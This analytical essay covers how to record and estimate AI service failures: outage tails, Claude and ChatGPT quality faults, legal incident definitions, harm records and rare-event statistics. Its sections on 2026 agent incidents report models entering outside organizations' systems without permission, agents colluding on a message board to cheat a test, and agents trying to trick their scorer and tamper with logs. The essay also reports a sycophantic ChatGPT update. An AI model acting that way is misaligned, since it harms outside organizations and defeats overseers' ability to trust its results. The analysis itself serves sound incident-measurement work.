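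A company can also lower its mean outage length without shortening any outage. Adding ten faults of 5 minutes each to the ten invented outages would cut the mean from 100 minutes to 52.5. In a talk for the monitoring company Datadog, de Vesine and Luck warn that mean repair times and raw incident counts create perverse incentives.

### Back-testing

The most direct check on a tail estimate is to make a forecast from old data and compare it with what happened next. Davidovič (2022), in *Measuring Reliability*, recommends such back-tests for models of reliability in general. For severe outages, the analyst fits the curve to the early years only, fixes the threshold and all other choices, and forecasts the longest incident of the next period. If incidents follow a power law above a threshold u and k of them are expected in that period, then

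chance that the longest is at most x = exp(−k × (x/u)^(−α))

and the median forecast is u × (k/0.693)^(1/α).

OpenAI's reports up to August 2024 can serve as the early data and the 96-day sample from 2026 as the test. In the early data, 25.75% of incidents lasted over 3 hours, with a slope of 1.01 from 3 to 10 hours and 0.27 from 10 to 24 hours. OpenAI published about 8.5 incidents a month over that period, a rate that predicts 27 in 96 days. The 2026 sample has 100, and the longest lasted 93 hours.

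| Forecast of the longest incident | 5% chance of less than | Median | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 incidents, slope 1.01 | 7 hours | 29 hours | 16 days |
| 100 incidents, slope 1.01 | 25 hours | 108 hours | 59 days |
| 100 incidents, slope 0.27 | 13 days | 8 years | Over 100,000 years |

The forecast of the number of incidents is off by a factor of almost four, far more than chance would explain. Growth, new products and more detailed reporting could all have contributed. Given the actual number of incidents, the slope of 1.01 predicts the duration of the longest one well. The slope of 0.27 predicts it badly, giving only a 1.5% chance that the longest incident would last 93 hours or less. But leaving out the 13 early rows that probably have no measurable duration changes that slope to 0.5 and raises the chance to about 21%, so the test no longer rules it out.

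This back-test has two weaknesses. The early data have one row for each affected service, while the 2026 sample has one for each incident. The 93-hour incident was a payment fault rather than an outage, so the test applies to published incidents, not outages.

One maximum tests a curve only weakly, because the range of even the best forecast in the table runs from 25 hours to 59 days. A better test is to move the cutoff forward, repeat the forecast for each new quarter, and record whether the longest incident was above or below the forecast median. If the forecasts are right and the quarters are independent, the chance of eight maxima in a row above the median is only 1 in 256. After such a run, the number of incidents over the threshold helps locate the error. If the forecast of that number was also too low, the forecast rate needs correcting, and if it was about right, the fitted tail is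 too light.

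## Recording and grading failures that do harm while the service runs

An availability log records whether a service responded, but not whether the response caused harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) breaks into another company's systems, uptime stays the same. An analyst has to find such failures in internal tickets, postmortems and public disclosures.

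Internal tickets record some of the failures that do harm while the service runs. Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% of high-severity Microsoft incidents as invalid output, made up of poor response quality (10.7 percentage points) and faulty content filters (3.8 points). They also counted a filter as faulty if it blocked valid prompts or answers, so not all of the 3.8 points were harmful failures.

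The true share of incidents with invalid output could be higher. The researchers gave each incident a single symptom, so an incident with both slow and garbled answers may count only as degraded performance. They also required a root cause analysis for each incident, which may have excluded many strange answers. These are hard to explain because they can result from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code bug or misuse by the customer.

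### Three faults in Claude's answers, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a quality failure. The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second began on August 25 and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third began on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates) and sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices.

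The share affected by the first fault depends on whether requests or users are counted. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. But about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests. The requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got far more bad answers than others. A record of such a fault needs to state what was counted and out of what total, since "30% affected" and "0.8% affected" are both correct.

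Treating every misrouted request as a failed one allows a rough comparison with an outage. From August 5 to 29, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, which is equivalent to 4.6 hours of total outage over those 24 days. From August 29 to September 4, the share was never above 16%, which is equivalent to at most 23 hours over six days. Up to September 4, the fault was therefore equivalent to at most 28 hours of total outage for Sonnet 4 users. The true loss was probably much smaller, because many of the misrouted requests still got a usable answer. This comparison doesn't measure how much worse those answers were.

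Anthropic's status page recorded the faults late and in pieces. The first post in *Model output quality* (2025) is from 00:15 UTC on September 9, 35 days after the first fault began. It describes two faults as already resolved, says they affected "a small percentage" or "some" of the requests to certain models, and refers to an incident opened the week before. The posts span almost nine days and do not overlap with the worst period.

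The entry's text does give dates for the faults, but they need checking too. It lists September 4 as the end of the Sonnet 4 fault. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began deploying the fix that day and finished on its own platform by September 16 and on Amazon's by September 18, the day after it closed the status entry. The fault lasted 30, 42 or 44 days, depending on which end date the analyst uses. The second fault probably has its own entry, since Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier report of bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and according to the postmortem the second fault affected those models from August 25 to 28.

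Anthropic began receiving complaints in early August but couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Its tests didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

### An over-agreeable ChatGPT, April 2025

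On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

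OpenAI took about three days to recognize this problem, compared with weeks for Anthropic's faults. Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Relying on users' approval generally makes harm harder to measure. OpenAI believes that a training signal it added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably made the model more agreeable. It also used ratings of this kind to help judge whether the update was an improvement. Users complain about garbled text, but many enjoy flattery, so complaints and ratings will undercount failures that please the person they harm.

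Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of people who received the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, which is an upper limit for any one week. Even if only one user in 100,000 had made a harmful decision because of the update (an invented rate), that would be up to 5,000 people. OpenAI acknowledges the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health but gives no count of people harmed.

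The accounts don't mention a status entry either. On the day the release finished, the status page listed OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for ChatGPT* (2025), which reports a 70-minute fault that may have affected "a small number of users". An availability study would include those 70 minutes but could easily omit the update, which potentially reached far more people and lasted several days.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

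Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that made answers worse. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code on March 4, 2026, and reversed the change on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. An instruction to write shorter answers reduced coding quality from April 16 to 20. At least one of the three was active on about 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20.

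The March 4 change is hard to classify as an incident. Nothing malfunctioned, and Anthropic told users about the new setting, but it later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". Counting the change as an incident would mean including a product decision because the company regretted it, and other companies may never label such decisions as mistakes. It is safer to mark it as a deliberate change and report totals with and without it.

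| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change or fault | August 5 | April 24 | March 4 |
| Investigation or recognition | Late August | April 27 | From early March |
| Last fix completed | September 18 | About April 29 | April 20 |
| Share affected, as published | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (first fault) | None | None |
| Full account | September 17 | May 2 | April 23 |

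In 2026, as in 2025, Anthropic's tests at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, and the instruction to give shorter answers lowered the score on one of them by 3%. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, an analyst needs to test each version on about 2,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points. Giving both versions the same questions reduces this number.

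As with outages, companies write full postmortems only for selected faults, so these three cases show how long a quality fault can last but not how often such faults happen.

### Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table adds a case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

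| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 10 to 13 | April to July | June 18 |
| Found | By Hugging Face in the week of July 13; linked to OpenAI's agents on July 20 | July 23 to 24 | – |
| Disclosed | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | July 27 to those affected; July 30 to the public | September 10 to the government |
| Affected | Hugging Face; four accounts on four other services | Three organizations | Australian government |
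| Company's description | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | "Unauthorized access" to real systems | – |
| Setting | Internal evaluation | Evaluation | – |

The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The description and the four accounts come from an earlier post (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the Anthropic dates come from Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic's own disclosure is *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

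An analyst can't rank the two cases by severity from the companies' descriptions. "Unprecedented" compares an event with earlier ones, and "unauthorized access" names a type of event, not the amount of harm it did.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases arose while the companies were testing their models, not while they were serving customers. OpenAI had reduced its products' usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it reported no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked. The harm fell on outsiders, so a log of the service customers use would not include it. The frequency of such events in tests also doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use, where the safeguards, the tasks and the amount of use are all different.

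How long a failure goes undetected depends heavily on what counts as detection. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the response didn't know how significant it was. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and then let the tests resume. An alert on July 19 led investigators to the agents, and OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face on July 20. The failure therefore went undetected for a few days if detection means the first observation, 40 days if it means opening the first security incident, and 55 days if it means making the link with Hugging Face.

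Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier observations as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In a harm record, detection should mean the moment someone who could stop the activity understood that it was harmful or out of bounds. By that rule, July 20 is the best detection date for the breach, and the earlier dates belong in a separate field for missed signals. One of those signals is the July 4 outage, where an internal availability log recorded a symptom of a harmful failure without anyone recognizing the cause.

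The start date needs a rule too. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior emerged more than two months before the incident. OpenAI's timeline puts the first unauthorized message between agents on May 12, slightly less than two months before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems but more than two months before the company discovered the breach.

Most of the delay at Anthropic came before the company started looking for incidents. The earliest event was in April, and the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had identified all three incidents by July 24, so the first went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks but was found within about a day of the review starting. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI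 models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked specifically for models that had reached the internet from tests meant to prevent internet access. It could therefore have missed other kinds of harm.

Because one disclosure prompted the other, the two aren't independent observations. Charting the cases by disclosure date would show a sudden cluster in late July, even though the events were spread over four months. Dating them by database entry would add more delay, since OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1 and covers events that began in April.

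The Australian government was told of the Medicare portal event 84 days after it happened. That interval includes the time before discovery and any delay between discovery and notification. These need separate fields because better monitoring leads to earlier discovery, while a reporting deadline shortens only the delay after discovery.

### Seven hundred agents, one incident

METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The number of incidents could therefore be anywhere from one to 700.

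| Unit | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents or test runs | About 700 | 6 |
| Outside organizations or services | 5 | 3 |
| Episodes with a shared cause | 1 | 1 to 3 |

OpenAI's total is more than a hundred times Anthropic's when counted by agents, but the two are similar when counted by organizations. Anthropic counted its six affected runs as three incidents, one for each organization. The incidents involved different models in different tests, which supports a count of three, but all three involved test environments that wrongly allowed internet access. The OECD lists them as a single entry in its database.

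The analyst should count the Hugging Face attack once when estimating how often such episodes happen. The agents shared information and sometimes followed each other's instructions, so when one agent decided to join, others became more likely to join too. The row should include the number of agents as a measure of the episode's size. It should also list each affected organization and its losses, because the number of agents doesn't measure harm to outsiders.

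A standard formula shows how little independent information the agents provide. If any two of n agents have outcomes with correlation ρ, the effective number of independent agents is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,200 agents, the effective number of independent agents is about 10 if the correlation is only 0.1, and 2 if it is 0.5. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. If all 1,200 had decided independently, the standard error of that share would be 1.4 percentage points, but with 10 effective agents it is about 16 points. These correlations are invented, and the true one may well be higher. Even so, the 58% is weak evidence of what a new group of agents would do.

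The dates that OpenAI set also limit the count. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only July 7 to 13. The agents began sending unauthorized messages in May and kept trying to enter OpenAI's own networks until July 19, so the figure of 700 covers one week of an episode that lasted about ten weeks. For events outside that week, the public record depends mainly on OpenAI's own account.

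### Legal thresholds as severity codes

Three laws define failures that a company must report, and each definition works as a severity code with two values, reportable or not.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss doesn't qualify, however dangerous it was, because at least one of these outcomes must have occurred.

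California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most capable AI models, defines a *critical safety incident* in four ways:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
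3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior don't count.

The fourth category doesn't require injury or damage, so the two codes can't be placed on one scale. A serious injury to a patient caused by a faulty medical AI product is a serious incident in the EU, but it is a critical safety incident in California only if one of the four conditions there also applies. A model that deceives its developer without harming anyone could be reportable in California but not in the EU.

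New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's term and largely the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. An earlier version of the bill also covered models acting on their own in ways that no user requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

| Law | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
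| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 1, 2027 |

The EU's high-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. The second row covers the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary code of practice for these models sets more specific reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

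Very little from the cases above would be recorded under these laws. Based on the published facts, the faults in Claude's answers meet neither definition. ChatGPT's over-agreeable behavior would count as a serious incident only if it led to one of the EU's four outcomes, such as serious harm to someone's health, and it would be difficult to prove that a particular conversation caused the harm.

The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. In the EU, it could count as serious harm to property, but the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, and how far the Act covers models still in research is debatable. In California, only the deception category could apply, since nobody reported an injury or damage near $1 billion. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents tried to trick the program that scored them and to tamper with logs, which is evidence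 of deception. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test measured skill at finding weaknesses in software and wasn't designed to make models evade OpenAI's controls. Careful readers could disagree about whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deadlines also don't shorten the longest delays, because they start only when the company discovers the incident or decides that it is reportable. If OpenAI discovered its incident on July 20, it would have had until August 4 to report it under California's rule. If the internal team's observation in late May counts as discovery, the deadline fell in mid-June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic told the affected organizations three days after identifying all the incidents, although the earliest had happened at least 12 weeks before. If a company never reviews its records, it could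 fail to discover an incident at all, and the deadline would never start.

Researchers will see few of the resulting reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymized and aggregated. The EU AI Act requires companies to report incidents to authorities but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. New York's oversight office will issue annual reports. The California and New York summaries may give a yearly count, but researchers can't estimate a severity distribution from a count alone, because they need a measured value for each incident.

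### A harm record

A more useful record keeps five properties of a failure apart.

- *Actual harm* is what people or organizations lost, in natural units where they exist, such as injuries, dollars or records exposed. "None found" and "not assessed" are different values.
- *Potential harm* is the worst outcome that was reasonably likely if one named circumstance had been different. Naming the circumstance lets another analyst dispute it.
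- *Reach* is the number of people, organizations or requests affected, with the denominator if anyone knows it, or a range.
- *Reversibility* is whether the harm can be undone fully, partly or not at all, and at what cost.
- *Time undetected* runs from the first harmful event to the moment when someone able to stop it understood what was happening.

The record should also state the setting (customer service, testing or training) and the date of the assessment. Here is a record of the Hugging Face case, based on the public accounts.

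| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Internal evaluation with reduced safeguards |
| Actual harm | Access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials; some private test data copied to a public dataset; cost of the response unknown |
| Potential harm | Harm to people who download models or datasets, if the agents had altered public files; no evidence that they did |
| Reach | Hugging Face, and four accounts on four other services; number of individuals unknown |
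| Reversibility | Partial: credentials can be replaced, but copied data can't be reliably recalled |
| Time undetected | At most five days at Hugging Face; nine days at OpenAI, counted from July 11 |
| Missed signals | Late May, July 4 and July 5 |
| Assessed | August 26, 2026 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the source for the first part of the actual harm and for the lack of evidence of tampering. OpenAI's August account is the source for the copied test data. The entry for potential harm is a judgment based on Hugging Face's role as a distributor of files that many other people use. Someone who thinks the agents were only trying to pass their test might choose a milder scenario. On actual harm alone, the case is a data breach of limited size. It ranks among the most severe AI incidents so far only if potential harm is counted, so anyone who ranks it there should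 say that they are counting potential harm.

Actual and potential harm need separate columns because databases otherwise mix them. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) treats the breach as a direct harm to property and organizational assets. That label is reasonable, but it doesn't record how close the event came to something worse. Adding the columns into one score would hide that information again, because the weight on potential harm would decide the ranking, much as the weight of 0.3 does for partial outages.

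An incident log can record an agent's behavior separately from the harm it caused. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five of the cases involved both, but the agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them. These scores complement the harm fields but can't replace them, because an agent can go far beyond its task without harming anyone, or do serious harm while following its instructions.

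The entries will change as investigations continue. On July 16, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach had affected its customers' or partners' data. On July 21, OpenAI named Hugging Face as the only outside organization affected, and a week later it added the four accounts on other services. An analyst should save each version with its date and compare incidents at the same age, such as 30 days after disclosure. Otherwise a recent incident may look less severe than an old one only because investigators have had less time to examine it.

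## Estimating how often rare harmful failures occur

A service may have no severe harmful failures on record, although its outage log usually contains at least a few severe outages. When it has none, the estimate of how often harmful failures occur has to start from the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each session has the same small probability p of a harmful failure, and sessions are independent. The chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

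(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

After a million sessions without a harmful failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million, or 3,000 in a billion. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users start at least a billion sessions every week. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion sessions without a harmful failure.

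The first few failures raise the bound only gradually, to about 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. Poor detection matters more. If monitoring catches only a tenth of failures, a million sessions with no recorded failures are still consistent with up to 30,000 failures per billion sessions. Dependence between sessions also weakens the bound. If the million sessions came from 10,000 users with 100 sessions each, and only certain users trigger the failure, the record is closer to 10,000 independent trials than to a million, and the bound is about 3 in 10,000 users.

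### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

A record that includes some failures and the total number of runs gives a much tighter estimate. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had tallied 122 test runs, 10 of which contained unsanctioned actions. That is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw within those tests. Testers choose tasks in which a model has the opportunity to misbehave, and most customers' sessions offer no such opportunity. The tested situation contributes to the deployment rate in proportion to how often it arises:

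contribution to the deployment rate = share of sessions like the test × failure rate in the test

| Share of sessions like the test (invented) | Failures per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 to 1,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 to 14 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

The company doesn't know what share of the tasks customers give its models are of the kind tested, and this uncertainty changes the estimate by a factor of 10,000. Sampling error changes it by a factor of 3.5. More test runs would therefore do little to improve the estimate, and the company would learn more by measuring that share.

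Rates also vary greatly between tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered an outside organization's systems, or about 4 in 100,000. The institute's rate is about 2,000 times as high, but the two tallies count different actions in different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that one set of models was safer. Safeguards may be weaker in a test than in a product, and a model may behave differently when its task looks artificial. If several of the 122 runs repeated the same scenario, the interval should be wider than 4% to 14%.

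### Severity ratings in public databases

Public databases of AI incidents document real harm, which tests usually don't. But most of these databases collect news stories, and few record losses that an analyst could add up.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which makes it possible to check how well press coverage tracks the number of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those reports with the press-based AI Incident Database. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and allowing for late news coverage raised it to no more than 0.20. The paper describes the shared period as 85 months, but its stated dates span 74, so the exact figures need checking. When the robotaxi company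 Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, incidents in the database rose while Cruise's reported collisions fell to nearly zero.

The paper also weights 75 self-driving incidents by severity.

| Rating | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

The weights add little information because 96% of incidents fall in the two lowest categories. The monthly count shows no trend, while the weighted series rises weakly (p = 0.078). The researchers suggest that incidents may be shifting toward higher impact, but three "substantial" cases are weak evidence of such a shift.

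The ratings are a bigger problem than the small numbers. They come from a field for national-security impact, in which no known fatal crash has a "severe" rating. One of the three substantial cases is a set of allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The weights add up to 180, but if the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 were both rated "severe", the total would be about 276, and those two crashes would account for 36% of it.

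*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a larger set of ratings from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The set covers 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident's description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5.

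Their paper ranks the ten kinds in two ways that readers could easily confuse. The first uses a score that rises with the severity ratings, and for direct harm it puts malicious content highest and environmental harm lowest. The second uses two indices of how unevenly incidents are spread over the rating levels. One index exactly reverses the direct severity ranking, and the other does too, except that two neighboring kinds swap places.

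The reversal occurs because the distance-based index is high when ratings are alike. If every incident had the same rating on all three pathways, the index would be 0.462. Environmental harm scores 0.461, so nearly all of its ratings must be the same, and its low severity score shows that they are at the bottom of the scale. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, but they also suggest that kinds of harm with high values may warrant closer examination. Anyone who followed only that suggestion would start with the kinds that have the fewest severe ratings.

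### Why ratings can't give a tail index

A tail index depends on ratios between severities, but ratings give only their order. Applying the two-point formula for outage durations, α = ln(S(a)/S(b)) / ln(b/a), to ratings requires knowing the ratio b/a. For direct financial harm, 332 incidents have a rating other than 1. If none of these is rated 0, 332 incidents are at level 2 or above and 10 are at level 5, so the numerator is ln(332/10) = 3.5. The denominator depends on how many times worse level 5 is than level 2, which the scale doesn't define.

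| Assumed meaning of the levels | Level 5 ÷ level 2 | α |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are amounts | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Each level is twice as bad as the last | 8 | 1.7 |
| Each level is ten times as bad as the last | 1,000 | 0.5 |

The same severity ratings are consistent with a thin tail, a moderately heavy tail or a tail with an infinite mean, depending on how much harm each level is assumed to represent. The weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 for self-driving incidents are also an assumption of this kind. The top level has no upper limit, so losses of ten million and ten billion dollars could both be rated 5. A database could solve most of these problems by defining its levels in dollars or injuries and recording the actual amount for every incident at the top level.

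### RiskNet's exponent

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident, with an exponent of about 2.53. This exponent describes news coverage and can't be used as α in an estimate of harm, because a fatal accident in a small town may get far fewer reports than an embarrassing chatbot.

The exponent is hard to interpret even as a measure of coverage, because Zhang and colleagues don't state whether it describes the survival function or the probability of each exact number of reports. If it describes the latter, the tail index would be one less than the exponent, or about 1.53.

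The grouping method also seems to cut off the tail. About 1,900 incidents have more than 20 reports. If sizes above 20 followed a power law, the largest incident would have about 460 reports with a tail index of 2.53, or 3,500 with an index of 1.53. The actual maximum is 151. For each report, the program searches for the 150 most similar ones by each of two methods, then requires every report in a group to match every other. The largest group is exactly the size of one report plus 150 matches, which suggests that the search limit set its size, rather than the amount of coverage. The biggest stories are probably split into several incidents.

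RiskNet also labels each incident with one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels. The model that assigned the labels matched the experts' choice only 54% of the time on test cases. The levels mainly describe the kind of use, so even perfect labels wouldn't measure the loss an incident caused. RiskNet is more useful for finding examples of a failure than for estimating how often severe failures occur.

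### Forecasting from graded transcripts

A company with access to its own transcripts can grade a random sample of sessions and count the harmful ones, without relying on news reports of harm. When failures are rare, the grader's false flags can far outnumber the real failures. If 1 session in 100,000 is harmful and an automatic grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, a million sessions produce about 10 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. People therefore need to check every flagged transcript.

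Counting failures also discards information about how likely each query was to cause one. A query that got a harmless answer may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one, and asking it again many times would reveal that chance. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast how the risk grows with the scale of deployment. In outline, such a forecast has five steps.

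1. Draw a sample of m queries that resemble real use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p.
3. Convert p to a score that can be extended without ever implying a probability above 1. One suitable score is s = −ln(−ln p).
4. Plot the highest scores against the logarithm of their rank and fit a straight line, as for the longest outages.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

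In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 sampled queries has p = 1 in 10,000 and the tenth worst has p = 1 in a million. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63, so a query that is ten times rarer scores about 0.41 higher. The worst of a million queries is a thousand times rarer than the worst of a thousand, which adds three such steps and gives a score of about −1.00, or p = 6.5%. No query in the sample was likely to produce a harmful answer even in a thousand attempts, but the worst query in a million is forecast to produce one about once in 15 attempts.

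The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the sample. If the tenth-worst query had p = 1 in 100,000, the forecast would fall to 0.9%. If it had p = 1 in 10 million, the forecast would rise to 18%. A real fit uses more than two points, which helps, but it still extrapolates far beyond them. Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to estimate the uncertainty and to test how well the curve fits and whether the sample reaches the tail.

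### Measuring very small probabilities

The second step takes many samples. If p is one in a million, a company would need about 18.5 million answers to one query to estimate p with a standard error of 23% of p. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, each conditional on the one before. For example, if an answer has to pass six levels of increasing harmfulness, and one in ten of the answers that reach each level passes it, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples at each level, or 6,000 in total, give the same standard error.

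Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe a related method that pauses partly written answers and shifts sampling toward those that seem more likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal state. In this kind of sampling, one of these partial answers might be copied ten times, with each copy counting for a tenth as much, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

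These methods improve the estimate for queries that the company has already thought to ask. They can't show which queries customers will send.

### Failures that the sample never reaches

Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. This is reasonable for a stable product with ordinary customers, but much less so after the release of a new tool, or when users share a way around the safeguards and thousands of them try it in a week. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, so that the forecast can change as usage changes.

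Failures with a separate, rare cause are harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) models queries as a mixture in which a small share ε comes from a different distribution. If the sample has m queries and the deployment has N, the forecast can miss these failures when mε is far below 1 and Nε is about 1 or more. With ε = 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of the rare ones, while a deployment of a million would contain about ten. The line fitted to the sample then describes only ordinary queries, and if the rare ones are worse, the forecast is too low however well the line fits.

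If a sample of 1,000 queries contains none from the rare group, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the group's share of all queries, or 3,000 in a million. The forecast can support a stronger claim only by assuming that no such group exists.

A later test of this kind of forecast was favorable but easy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases, for a total of 7,725 queries. The researchers put a random 30% in an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst query in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, then

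chance that the worst of n queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

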